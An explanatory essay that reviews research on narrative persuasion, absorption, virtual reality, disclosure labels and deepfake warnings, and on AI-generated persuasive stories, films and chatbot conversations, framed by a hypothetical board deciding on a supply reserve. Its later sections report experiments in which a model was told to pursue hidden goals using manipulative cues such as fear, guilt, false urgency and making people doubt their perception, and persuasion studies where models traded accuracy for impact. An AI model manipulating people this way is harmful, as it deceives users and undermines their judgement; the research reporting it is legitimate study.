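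There is good evidence that attachment to characters is a separate mechanism. Several experiments have found that people who identify with a character, temporarily adopting that person's outlook and goals, move towards the character's opinions. In a 2015 study by Jonathan Cohen and colleagues, people read about two characters who disagreed over demonstrations on an Israeli campus. Readers became more moderate if they identified with the character they disagreed with, and more extreme if they identified with the one they agreed with. So a film that gives the finance director's doubts to a sympathetic character isn't necessarily balanced, because each viewer may identify with the character who already thinks as they do.

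The next mechanism is imagery. Readers who picture an event vividly may feel as if it happened to them, and people tend to trust their own experience. Green and Appel concede that researchers have seldom tested this directly in stories. In one study, people who had practised forming vivid mental images became more absorbed in a story and behaved more helpfully afterwards. In another, adding pictures to a story about mental illness made readers engage with it more and argue against it less. The older experiments on imagined election victories and headaches also fit the idea, though they didn't use stories.

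The last is emotional flow, the shifts between feelings such as fear, relief and dread that keep an audience watching. Two studies in which people tracked their feelings through a story found that bigger shifts went with more absorption. It is much less clear that the shifts themselves change minds. They can also reduce absorption if viewers find the film corny or sentimental.

### What the pooled studies found

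*Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion* (2025) reviewed 17 meta-analyses, which are studies that combine the results of many earlier ones. The largest meta-analysis of absorption itself, *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014), covers 132 effect sizes from 76 articles.

They worked with correlations, which run from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship:

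| What went with greater absorption | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Emotional responses that fit the story | 0.57 |
| Attitudes that fit the story | 0.44 |
| Intentions that fit the story | 0.31 |
| Beliefs that fit the story | 0.26 |
| Critical thoughts | -0.20 |

People who were more absorbed in a story tended to have fewer critical thoughts, but the relationship was modest. Absorption was associated with only about 4% of the variation in critical thoughts (the squared correlation). Its link with emotion was far stronger, which is unsurprising because researchers define absorption partly by emotional involvement.

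Van Laer and colleagues suggest that critical thoughts may depend on how much the story matters to the person. Someone who may lose money will want to check an implausible detail that someone reading for pleasure can let pass. This is reassuring about directors, who have more reason to care about shipping than a student does about a boy on an ice floe. But the paper offers this only as a possible explanation for a weak result and doesn't test it.

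The researchers also write of absorption's "effects", although many of the underlying results are correlations between two questionnaires. People often fill in both within a few minutes, and a good mood can raise both scores. The researchers found signs of this. Studies using the Green and Brock scale had an average correlation of 0.34 across all outcomes, compared with 0.56 for studies using other scales. Most of the studies using other scales had first asked people a set of cheerfully worded questions about their feelings.

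Another approach is to give some people a story and others a leaflet or a list of arguments, and compare how much each group changes. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) pooled 14 experiments of this kind. Immediately afterwards, the stories had the larger effect, by 0.14 standard deviations. If a leaflet left half its readers in favour of a policy, a difference of that size would mean that a story left about 56% in favour. This is a small difference, but it could decide a close vote.

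Absorption also seems to explain little of the advantage. Oschatz and Marker estimated that about 0.01 of the 0.14 arose because stories were more absorbing. They warn that few of the studies had measured absorption and that the estimate is shaky. Still, one would expect a larger figure if absorption were the main reason stories persuade.

They found that stories changed attitudes and intentions more than other messages did, but showed no clear advantage at changing beliefs. Similarly, an earlier meta-analysis by Zebregs and colleagues (2015) found that statistics had more influence than stories on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. If a board responded this way, its directors would leave the film more willing to spend $20 million, with much the same opinion as before about the chance of a blockade. That should worry them, unless the film has changed their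 view of the loss or of what they owe their employees.

The pattern isn't settled, however. According to *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025), a newer meta-analysis, stories about environmental problems increase both people's sense of risk and their intention to act, while the effect of statistics depends more on circumstances. A sense of risk is at least partly a belief about how likely something is. Most of the experiments that Oschatz and Marker pooled were about health, and stories may work differently for environmental dangers such as floods.

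### Whether the effect grows with time

Some psychologists think a story can become more persuasive after it ends. Markus Appel and Tobias Richter reported such a result in 2007 and called it a sleeper effect. One proposed explanation is that people keep thinking about the characters and notice things in their own lives that seem to confirm the story. If this happens to directors, a board that waits a week to vote will be more influenced by the story than one that votes at once.

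There is little replication evidence for the effect. Van Laer and colleagues said in 2014 that it needed more research, and in 2024 Green and Appel still cited the 2007 study as their example of it. The pooled experiments provide an indirect check. At follow-ups one day to six months later, about two months on average, stories were more persuasive than other messages by 0.16 standard deviations. This was not significantly different from the 0.14 measured at the start, so Oschatz and Marker found no sign that the advantage of stories grows over time.

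Oschatz and Marker interpret the steady gap to mean that the effects of both kinds of message fade at the same rate. The gap would also be steady if neither effect faded, or if both grew by the same amount. Researchers would have to compare each kind of message with no message at all to know which happened, and Oschatz and Marker left out such comparisons.

They also found that the advantage was slightly smaller in studies with later follow-ups, by about 0.002 standard deviations per day, which they describe as close to zero. Over 60 days, though, that adds up to 0.12, most of the original advantage, so the claim that the effect persists is less secure than it sounds. Over a week the drop is only about 0.01, so a board that waits a week shouldn't expect the film's effect to have worn off. The delay is still useful because it gives someone time to check the figures.

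### Headsets

If stories work by making people feel present in another world, virtual reality should make them work better. *Present, empathetic, and persuaded* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2024) combined 25 studies that compared stories in more and less immersive media, such as a headset and an ordinary screen. The more immersive versions gave people a much stronger sense of being there, but they were only slightly more persuasive and produced only slightly more empathy, although the film-maker Chris Milk had called virtual reality the "ultimate empathy machine" in 2015. The immersive versions had no significant effect on transportation, but only four of the studies measured it.

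Feeling present in a place and being absorbed in a story are apparently different experiences. Someone can feel present on a virtual dock and still be bored. This suggests that a sponsor would gain more from a good script than from expensive equipment. Similarly, the ministers in the Emirates could have found the bottled air overpowering without getting much of a story from it.

A larger and more recent analysis points the same way. Canet and Marin-Garcia (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Immersive Media on Prosociality*, covered 85 studies of how virtual reality affects people's responses to groups who face stigma or exclusion, and found a small-to-moderate improvement. Immersion had a larger effect on emotional empathy (sharing someone's feelings) than on cognitive empathy (working out what they think). The practitioners' claim that leaders must feel a future to understand it depends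 on both kinds of empathy. A minister who shares a refugee's fear for ten minutes may be no better at predicting what refugees will do.

Canet and Marin-Garcia used only measurements taken immediately after the experience, and most of the participants were students. Neither analysis covered how well people spot errors or make choices.

### From fewer objections to worse decisions

People absorbed in a story do tend to object less, both in the false-note test and in the pooled correlations. People also resist stories less than other messages when the two are compared. The tendency is usually modest, and researchers have mostly observed it in people who happened to be absorbed. The impaired-reasoning view also requires that people who object less make worse decisions, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

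These studies score people by how closely they agree with the story, but whether agreement is good depends on the story, which is part of the difficulty. Green and Appel describe a 2013 study in which women watched a film about cervical cancer. The more absorbed viewers learned more facts about the disease and were more willing to go for screening, which was presumably the right response. Absorbed readers in the mall experiments were also persuaded by a story, but they probably didn't end up better informed, because they drew a conclusion about stabbings that a single case couldn't support.

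Raising fewer objections can also be an improvement, as when a smoker stops arguing with a sound warning. A 2021 meta-analysis by Raymond Mar and colleagues found that stories are also easier to understand and remember than explanatory texts. An executive who still remembers in March what the film showed about stock levels has an advantage over one who has forgotten the report.

This gives little support to the defenders of vivid futures, because nobody has shown that absorbed people make better decisions either. The cervical cancer study measured how absorbed the women were but did not assign them to be more or less absorbed, so those who learned most may simply have been paying the most attention. Some results are also hard to reconcile with sound judgement. In a 1999 study by Jeffrey Strange and Cynthia Leung, a story about a pupil leaving school changed readers' beliefs about why pupils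 drop out, even though they had been told beforehand that the case was not typical. A facilitator who says that a blockade is "plausible, not probable" gives a similar warning.

### An experiment that could settle it

To test whether absorption impairs decisions, researchers would need a choice with a right answer, such as whether the manufacturer should buy the $20 million reserve of parts. They could make two films with the same characters, music and length. In one, the shift manager finds records showing that customers who left during the last port closure never came back, which makes the reserve worth buying. In the other, she only hears a rumour about a different industry, so the planners' original figures stand and the board should decline. Each film would also contain a few planted errors.

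The experiment would then need to make half the viewers of each film more absorbed than the rest, while showing them all the same material. One way is to give half of them a good review beforehand and the other half a bad one. A bad review might make people more critical as well as less absorbed, so it would be wise to repeat the experiment with enthusiastic or bored fellow viewers instead of reviews. Before and after the film, everyone would estimate the chance of each step and the size of the loss. They would then decide whether to buy, with a cash reward for choosing correctly.

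The important result is the difference in how often people buy after each film. In an invented example, 70% of the less absorbed viewers buy after the film with the records and 30% after the film with the rumour. If the figures for absorbed viewers are 75% and 60%, absorption has made them worse at recognising good evidence, which would strongly support the impaired-reasoning view. If they are 85% and 30%, absorption has helped, as the practitioners would predict. If they are 80% and 40%, absorption has increased buying by the same amount after both films, which helps viewers when the evidence is sound and harms them when it isn't.

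Researchers would need about 780 people in each of the four groups, or more than 3,100 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference (0.2 standard deviations) in how well the two sets of viewers tell the films apart. They won't be able to recruit that many company directors, so the first version would have to use ordinary managers or members of the public, followed by a smaller study of executives to see whether they behave differently.

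## What AI generation adds to a persuasive future

In the research on absorption, people wrote nearly all the stories, and everyone in a group usually read the same text. Unlike Green and Brock, a head of procurement with a generative model can have a blockade story within a minute, put each director's own commute into it, turn it into a film, or generate forty versions and keep one. Some of these options add more persuasive force than others, and the results for personal tailoring, which people often worry about most, are mixed.

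### AI against human writers

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared messages from AI models with messages from people. Across 17,422 participants, the AI messages were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, which is effectively no difference. The true average could plausibly lie between 0.05 in favour of people and 0.09 in favour of AI.

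The studies' results varied more than chance would explain. When the researchers considered the model, the topic and the format together, AI did better in conversation than in a single message. But they estimated five such differences from only 12 results and warn that the analysis may have fitted noise. Their search ended in May 2025, so the newest model it covered was Claude 3.7. Only one of the seven studies was about storytelling.

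A sponsor benefits from an AI version that works only as well as the alternative, because it costs much less. Unum used the savings across all four of its scenarios, but another company could use them to make a different film for each director.

In *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) gave 100 students 50 minutes each to write an entertaining short story on a set topic, such as a creative saleswoman, and gave ChatGPT the same 100 assignments. Another 380 people then read one story each, with no mention of AI until the end. On a seven-point scale of transportation, or absorption in the story, the students' stories averaged 4.90 and ChatGPT's 4.65, a difference of 0.21 standard deviations. Readers found both kinds equally enjoyable and original. On average, they couldn't reliably tell whether a student or ChatGPT had written a story, though heavy chatbot users did somewhat better.

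Pronouns seem to explain most of the difference in absorption. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 2.8% of the students' stories and 0.2% of ChatGPT's. Stories with more personal pronouns absorbed readers more, and once the researchers accounted for this, the remaining difference could have been due to chance. A sponsor could presumably remove much of the original difference by asking ChatGPT for a first-person story.

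The comparison is old, since ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 in September 2023, and the human writers were students, not novelists. Appel and colleagues say more recent studies conflict. In one from 2025, readers enjoyed AI-written romance and science fiction more than stories by graduate students.

### Writing yourself into a future

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write in the first person about their own lives in a possible future, with help from an AI system from the University of Michigan. The system has four agents, which are separately instructed language models.

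A participant first answers questions about daily life, such as how they get to work. An agent called the Initializer uses the answers to write how the event would begin for that person, and this opening appears at the top of the page. The Predictor forecasts how the event would affect them, and the Storyteller combines the opening and the forecast into a short plot, which the participant doesn't see. Whenever the participant pauses for a third of a second while writing, the Autocompleter uses the plot to suggest the next few words. They can press a key to accept the words or keep typing. Across two experiments, people accepted 4,068 of 23,496 suggestions, about one in six.

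In early tests, people objected when they typed "I was" and the Autocompleter supplied a feeling they didn't have. The researchers therefore told it to leave thoughts and emotions to the writer. They also designed it never to state the policy argument, which they say was meant to reduce counterarguing. Participants may also be slow to object to a story they wrote themselves.

The first experiment had 1,007 participants, all American adults. One group spent about six minutes writing about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. A second group read an expert-written story about a girl whose cancer had been cured by a new treatment. A third group used the same writing system as the first to write about an unrelated subject, either meeting a celebrity or sounds turning into colours. The second experiment, about a cyberattack on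 satellites, had 894 participants. Its expert-written story was a scenario from a NATO workshop, and the unrelated subjects were the same.

The researchers then measured psychological closeness, meaning how near the risk felt to the person's own life, and support for policies to deal with it. The table shows how far the As-If Machine group exceeded each of the others, in standard deviations:

| Outcome and comparison group | Science funding | Satellite security |
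|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the expert story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Attitudes, against the expert story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (may be chance) | 0.67 |

The effect on closeness was almost the same in both experiments. The effect on attitudes was small for science funding but large for satellites. In the satellite experiment, the average person who wrote with the system was more supportive than about 70% of those who had read the NATO scenario. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who wrote with the system rated the personal importance of satellite security at 83, compared with 72 for the NATO group and 69 for the group that wrote about something else.

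A difference in subject weakens the science comparison. The expert story was a hopeful one about a cure, while the As-If Machine group wrote about a delay caused by cuts. One of the two closeness questions was how easily people could imagine cuts affecting them, so some of the 0.36 may come from the story's subject rather than from how people encountered it. In the satellite experiment, both groups dealt with the everyday effects of an attack, so the similar result there is reassuring.

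### Who changed their minds, and why

People who knew little about science funding became more supportive, by 0.32 standard deviations compared with those who read about the cure, while people who knew more about it didn't change. With satellites, both groups became more supportive, by 0.68 and 0.47, and the difference between the two could be chance.

Ashkinaze and colleagues think that feeling close to a risk has more effect on attitudes that aren't already settled. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites in the previous two years, and participants' politics predicted their views on it much better than their views on satellites. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't vary how settled people's opinions were, and the experiments differed in other ways, including the questions participants answered.

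The researchers also measured transportation to estimate whether absorption or closeness better explained the change in attitudes. They combined both experiments and compared the system with the expert stories. Closeness explained more of the change. The effect through closeness alone was 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 through closeness and then absorption, and about zero through absorption alone. Together these paths accounted for 59% of the effect on attitudes. This fits the pooled story experiments, in which absorption explained very little of stories' advantage over other messages.

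However, the analysis is correlational. The researchers assigned people to write or to read, but they couldn't control how close people felt to a risk, and they measured closeness, absorption and attitudes in the same sitting. Someone might say that satellites felt relevant because they had already decided that satellites matter. The calculation also assumes that closeness leads to absorption, but absorption in a story could equally make its subject feel closer.

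In the satellite experiment, about a third of participants' comments on what had worked described discovering how much of daily life relies on satellites, often mentioning card and phone payments. Practitioners hope for this kind of learning, which resembles what happens when the invented film shows directors a loss their planners had missed.

Other comments were less encouraging. In the science experiment, the 14-month wait was both the second most common subject of praise and the second most common complaint. Some thought it was far too long for the illness in their story. In the satellite experiment, the most common complaint was implausibility, and one person called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Two people reported that the system had added false personal details, such as a phone call to an aunt who had died. A film that put a director's family into a blockade could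 contain similar errors, and they would be more public.

Complaints about plausibility were more common in the experiment where attitudes changed more, so implausible details didn't stop the method from working. This should worry a board that relies on its members to notice when a story becomes implausible.

Some participants also said they got so interested in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. Others said the satellite story never explained how better security would have prevented the attack. A director who writes about the ninth month of a blockade could similarly end up with a strong wish to act but no better idea of whether a $20 million reserve of parts would help. None of the questions about closeness or attitudes covered the likelihood of an attack, so it is unclear from the results whether participants had raised their estimate of the chance, the loss or neither.

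Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that their system could "make real or manufactured risks feel personally relevant to a targeted audience", whether or not the content was accurate. They think the system is probably less dangerous than material people only watch, because participants write the story and can reject any suggestion. They also told participants the general scenario beforehand, but they point out that someone else could leave out that disclosure, and that whoever runs the system chooses the scenario and how hard the agents steer. Their results also give reason for caution about the protection writing provides, because participants' sense of control over the story had no measurable relationship with their attitudes afterwards.

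The system is free to download, and setting up a new scenario takes one text file. Its agents run on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, so a sponsor wouldn't need an advanced model to copy it.

### Facts and personal details

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the As-If Machine as a whole. They never compared it with a version that had the same writing task but a generic opening, so the results don't show whether personal tailoring caused its success.

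The largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that tailoring an argument to the person adds little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a set of statements before and after. In some groups the model received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in others it also received details such as age and party. On average, personalisation moved people only another 0.43 percentage points, and no version of it added as much as one point.

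The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence. The models moved opinion by 10.6 points when told to concentrate on information, and by 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible. No other strategy, including storytelling, did as well as providing information, and appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the basic instruction. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to concentrate on information, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise.

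These results don't contradict the As-If Machine experiments, because Hackenburg and colleagues adapted the arguments to the person, while Ashkinaze and colleagues made the person the main character. A few minutes with a chatbot told to use stories is also very different from watching a film. But the results suggest that the numbers on the screen may be the most persuasive part of an AI-generated future, rather than the music.

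The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This is a difficult case for the view that manipulation begins when reasoning is impaired, because a listener who is weighing 25 pieces of evidence seems to be reasoning well. But some of the evidence is false, and nobody can check 25 claims in the nine minutes that the average conversation lasted.

Being able to reply didn't protect people either. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Simone Chambers's preference for speech that an audience can answer depends on speakers taking more care when they expect questions. But a chatbot can produce an answer to every question for as long as the listener keeps asking. A sponsor might therefore persuade directors more by letting them question a simulated shift manager from the blockade than by showing them a film,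 and the questioning would look like the more open procedure.

The effect also lasted. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change.

### Picking the best of many drafts

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested how much a sponsor could gain by choosing among several versions of a message. They trained a second model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. With open models, which anyone can download, this added 2.3 percentage points to the shift. One small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as one version of the much larger GPT-4o. With the leading commercial models the gain was only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to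 matter much.

The gain from such a method depends heavily on how well the judge can recognise the most persuasive draft. If a sponsor's drafts differ in persuasiveness with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best of 12 will on average be 1.63 standard deviations, or about 3.3 points, better than a typical one. A judge who could always recognise the best draft would get that full gain, but no real judge is that good. If the judge's scores have a correlation of only 0.3 with the drafts' true effects, the gain falls to 0.3 × 3.3, or about 1 point. With 40 drafts it would still be only about 1.3 points.

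Generating more drafts helps much less than being able to predict which draft will persuade the target. A head of procurement who tests forty stories about a blockade on her colleagues may learn mostly what upsets them, rather than what would upset the directors she wants to persuade. If she could predict the directors' reactions well, even a dozen drafts would be worrying.

In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) at Rutgers University and Netflix built an artificial judge of a story's effect on its readers. They wanted AI stories to have the rises and falls of human ones. They found that a standard model writing stand-up comedy put a punchline in nearly every passage, while a human comedian alternates between setting up a joke and delivering it.

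They divided human stories and comedy routines into short passages and had one model, standing in for readers, score each for suspense or humour from 0 to 100. They trained a second model to predict the score of the next passage. When the system writes a new story, the second model sets a target score for each passage, a third model writes six versions, and the first model scores them. The system keeps the version closest to the target. If the target is 70 and the versions score 40, 52, 58, 71, 80 and 90, it keeps the version that scored 71.

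This method brought the pattern of suspense or humour 12% to 35% closer to that of human stories, and the plots stayed mostly coherent. But the same stand-in reader picked the passages and graded the results, which probably inflated the results. The researchers checked its scores against those of ten people and found broad agreement, although differences of less than 10 points meant little. They didn't test whether people preferred the finished stories or changed their minds after reading them.

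The method was meant to imitate good storytellers, but someone could adapt it to make readers as anxious as possible. A sponsor has a reason to try, because emotional shifts in a story are linked to readers' absorption in it.

### Films made to order

AI can now produce an entire persuasive video without a human editor. *CogenPVG* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a topic and a position and returns a finished film. One agent searches the web for evidence and builds the arguments, looking for precise figures and authoritative institutions. Other agents divide the arguments into chapters, give each chapter an emotion and matching music, generate the pictures and voice, and highlight numbers and emotive words in the captions. At every stage a critic agent sends the work back for improvement, and several of the critics check whether it conveys the intended feeling.

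The researchers had the system make films arguing both sides of 36 topics. They report that these films were more persuasive than films from other automatic systems. They compared films only with other films, so their tests can't show whether a director would be more persuaded by a film like these than by a good memo.

AI's ability to argue either side is useful to a board as well as to a sponsor. If the head of procurement brings a film in favour of local sourcing, the finance director can have an equally polished one against it by the afternoon. The head of procurement would then lose the advantage of having the only film, but the board would be little better off if the figures in both were unreliable.

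Realism also has an effect when people share the material outside the meeting. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) used 21 pairs of videos, each pairing a clip from a generator such as Sora 2 or Veo 3 with one made by people on the same topic. It linked overconfidence in spotting AI-made video to an intention to share the clips. A manager who is sure they would recognise a fake may be the one who forwards the blockade film to the warehouse. Knowing that AI made a film can lower trust in it. In *PaperTok* (2026), a test of AI-made science videos, it did so for two-thirds of researchers but only 36% of the general audience.

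### Does frightening people work?

Experiments at Google DeepMind give the head of procurement some reason to doubt that the most frightening version will be the most persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, investment and health in each country.

Participants gave an opinion and then learned more about the subject in one of three ways. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had given a hidden goal and told to use specific manipulative techniques. Others talked to the same model with the same kind of goal, but with no instruction to manipulate and orders not to invent facts or deceive. The rest turned over cards with one-sided arguments. Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a small bonus.

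The researchers looked for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- disparaging other people or groups
- making someone doubt their surroundings
- making someone doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

In the policy conversations, the model used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only the goal.

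The results varied by subject. On investment, both versions of the model changed more opinions than the cards did and got more people to stake their bonus, and the version with manipulative instructions was best at strengthening opinions people already held. On public policy, both versions were better than the cards at changing opinions and getting signatures, but they didn't raise significantly more in donations, and neither version was clearly better than the other. On health, where people chose between two invented food supplements, the version with only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions, while the manipulative version reversed more opinions than the cards or the other version. The health cards looked like reviews from other users, which may have made them unusually persuasive.

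In the policy conversations, people were less likely to change their minds when the model had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it had disparaged others or made them doubt their surroundings. None of these cues was clearly linked to what people did afterwards.

The finding doesn't establish that fear is ineffective. The researchers didn't randomly choose which participants the model would frighten, and it may have used fear when someone was already resisting. They also tested only typed conversation, and studied AI as the persuader, not as a tool for people making persuasive material. Film differs from typed conversation because it can show a drowning sailor but can't adjust when a viewer resists. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of AI-written messages in which emotional appeals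 seemed less persuasive than logical ones, which agrees with the finding.

### Choices with a right answer

Most of these experiments measured only whether people changed their minds, but Marusich and colleagues tested how well people decided. They asked 320 people to judge, from a short table of facts, whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone also saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation of it.

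The explanations didn't make people more accurate. People who read the neutral explanation followed the AI more often than those who saw only its prediction, and the increase was at least as large when the AI was wrong as when it was right. The extremely persuasive version raised that rate less, perhaps because people distrusted its exaggerated language. Fewer people outperformed the AI after reading either persuasive version (about 23%, against 31% in the other two groups), but that difference could be due to chance.

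This is the pattern to expect if a fluent account raises agreement whether or not it is correct. The result is only indirect evidence about AI-generated futures, since a paragraph on why a student will probably fail has no plot and nothing frightening in it. The explanation that people followed most was neutrally worded, so a board that looked out only for dramatic language would have missed it.

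None of these experiments tested an executive or official making a real choice. The participants were mostly online volunteers who worked alone for a few dollars and were responsible for nobody else. Akbulut and colleagues came closest to real stakes, but their bonus was about £3 at most and they invented the funds, supplements and charities. Participants could not consult a finance director, call a long-standing supplier or spend a week checking the figures. The same conversation can also affect populations differently. Akbulut and colleagues found that Indian participants differed from British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons.

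A board could be harder or easier to persuade. The As-If Machine changed attitudes least among people who already knew about science funding, which suggests that experienced directors would be harder to persuade. But a manufacturer's directors may know a great deal about shipping and still have almost no idea what a year without it would be like.

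## Does knowing that material is invented or AI-made protect the viewer?

Experienced directors may be harder to persuade, and a board could also protect its members by telling them when the material they are watching is invented or AI-made. If manipulation depends on concealment, accurate labels should remove most of the danger.

A film about a blockade could carry three different labels. "This is fiction" means that the events never happened. "AI made this" means that a model may have supplied the details. "The head of procurement chose this future because she wants you to approve local sourcing" explains why the directors are watching this film and not another. Most experiments have tested the AI label. The third label, which identifies the sponsor and her motive, matters most to the concealment view, but the closest test of it used a chatbot, not a film or a story.

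### What an AI label does to a story

Chu and Liu (2024), in *Can AI tell good stories?*, had ChatGPT write new versions of stories used in earlier studies. They swapped some labels, so that some people read a human story believing AI had written it, and others read an AI story believing a person had. They wrote in Down To Earth that more than 2,000 people read the stories.

In three experiments, the AI label made readers less absorbed in the story and less likely to accept what it implied, and led them to raise more objections. The concealment view would predict these results.

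The AI's writing had a different effect from the label. In two of the three experiments described in Neuroscience News' *AI-Written Stories Rated Lower Due to Bias, Not Quality*, ChatGPT's versions provoked fewer objections than the human ones, and in the other there was no clear difference. Readers were less absorbed in ChatGPT's version in one experiment and about equally absorbed in the other two. So a sponsor who uses ChatGPT without disclosing it may face fewer objections than one who hires a writer, while a sponsor who discloses it loses some of that advantage.

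A later experiment, *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), found a weaker effect. Americans read one of two very short stories by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, credited to a person, to AI or to nobody. Among the 254 people in the main analysis, average ratings on a seven-point scale were 4.72 when the story was credited to a person, 4.52 when it was credited to AI and 4.37 when no author was named. These differences could easily be due to chance. But the study was too small to detect a small penalty for the AI label, and it measured qualities such as enjoyment and originality rather than absorption or objections, so it doesn't contradict Chu and Liu.

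The label did change how much work readers thought had gone into the story. They typically guessed that the human author had spent about 148 minutes on it and the AI about 6. Directors may likewise give a scenario more weight if they imagine a strategy team spent weeks on it. But a label can help only if people remember it, and 43 of the 300 people Todasco and Cesare recruited could not correctly answer a question about who had written the story they had just read.

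### Stories set in the future

An AI label may be less effective on stories about the future. In *Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation*, Messingschlager and Appel (2022) used only stories written by people but told some readers that an AI had written them. In the first experiment, 325 Germans read about a couple saying a last goodbye or a couple running late for a flight. Absorption averaged 4.91 on a seven-point scale among readers who thought a person had written the story and 4.35 among those who thought an AI had, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations.

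The second experiment had 489 American participants and added science fiction. The label reduced absorption in stories set in the present by 0.45 standard deviations again, but in science fiction by only 0.17, which could be chance. Messingschlager and Appel suggest that readers doubt a machine can write about feelings it has never had, but find it better suited to writing about a world full of advanced technology. If this explanation is right, an AI label would give viewers the least protection from the kind of material that sponsors of AI-generated futures want to show them.

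But both science-fiction stories were about robots. In one, a girl talks to a sentient robot, and in the other a woman meets a robot spider. A film about a blockade would show laid-off workers and bare shelves, and a machine has no experience of losing a job, whether the film is set today or in 2031. Directors might therefore respond to the label as readers did for the story about the couple saying goodbye. A scenario about household robots would be closer to the science fiction.

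Absorption seems to explain little of why stories persuade, so reducing it may not reduce persuasion much. Messingschlager and Appel didn't measure whether anyone's opinions changed.

### Labels on policy arguments

In experiments that measured opinions directly, labeling policy messages as AI-generated had almost no effect on how much they persuaded people. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a short AI-written argument on one of four policy questions, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Some people were told that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

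The arguments moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Labeling them as AI-written made a difference of 0.11 points compared with no label, and the true difference is probably no more than about 2 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so the small difference wasn't due to people ignoring the label. It also wasn't due to people already knowing, since only 31% of those without a label guessed that AI had written the argument.

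People can think less of a source without being less influenced by it. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants rated an adviser as less competent when they knew it was AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. Similarly, a board could think less of a film because it was made with AI and still vote as the film's sponsor hoped.

The messages Gallegos and colleagues used relied on evidence and expert opinion, which readers can assess regardless of who wrote them. The researchers expect a label to matter more for personal, human-sounding messages. That would explain why labels had a larger effect on Chu and Liu's stories. It also suggests that an AI label would weaken a shift manager's account of the ninth month of a blockade more than it would weaken a list of shipping figures.

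Labels also have a larger effect when a picture seems to prove that something happened. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-made images. Various labels reduced belief in what the posts implied by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. A plain "AI-generated" label reduced belief by 0.14 in the first experiment, and a label that also warned that the image could mislead people reduced it by 0.34 in the second.

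Labeling a photograph of an arrest as AI-made takes away the viewer's only evidence for the arrest. But the same label gives the directors little reason to change their minds about the blockade, because they already know it is invented. The label would be more useful on a shot that looks like archive footage of the last port closure.

### Confessions that never happened

Green and Brock found that telling readers a story was fiction made no detectable difference to its influence, but a video can look much more like proof than a story does. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested the effect of telling people beforehand that a video is a deepfake, a realistic fake of someone saying or doing something they never said or did.

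Three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 people, used videos of fictional characters making confessions. In the first two, a local official called John Carter, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admitted taking a bribe. In the third, a vegan influencer called Amelia Palmer confessed to eating a burger. Some viewers first read a specific warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others read only a general warning that deepfakes exist.

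After the specific warning, 69%, 82% and 60% of the viewers of the fake videos in the three experiments thought they had watched a deepfake. Many of them mentioned flaws in the picture, not the warning, as their reason. The table shows how many viewers judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason:

| Video | No warning | Specific warning | Warned viewers who thought it was fake |
|---|---|---|---|
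| Bribe, first experiment | Not tested | 53% | 54% |
| Bribe, second experiment | 86% | 47% | 45% |
| Burger | 88% | 56% | 50% |

The 45% includes people who saw only the general warning. When background noise hid the incriminating words in the bribe video, only 10% to 12% judged Carter guilty based on it.

The warning helped considerably, but about half of the warned viewers still relied on a confession that never took place. Even people who accepted that the video was fake relied on it almost as often as warned viewers in general. The general warning also reduced judgements of guilt without making people more likely to think the video was fake. Warnings therefore seem to work partly by making people more cautious, not only by convincing them that a particular video is false.

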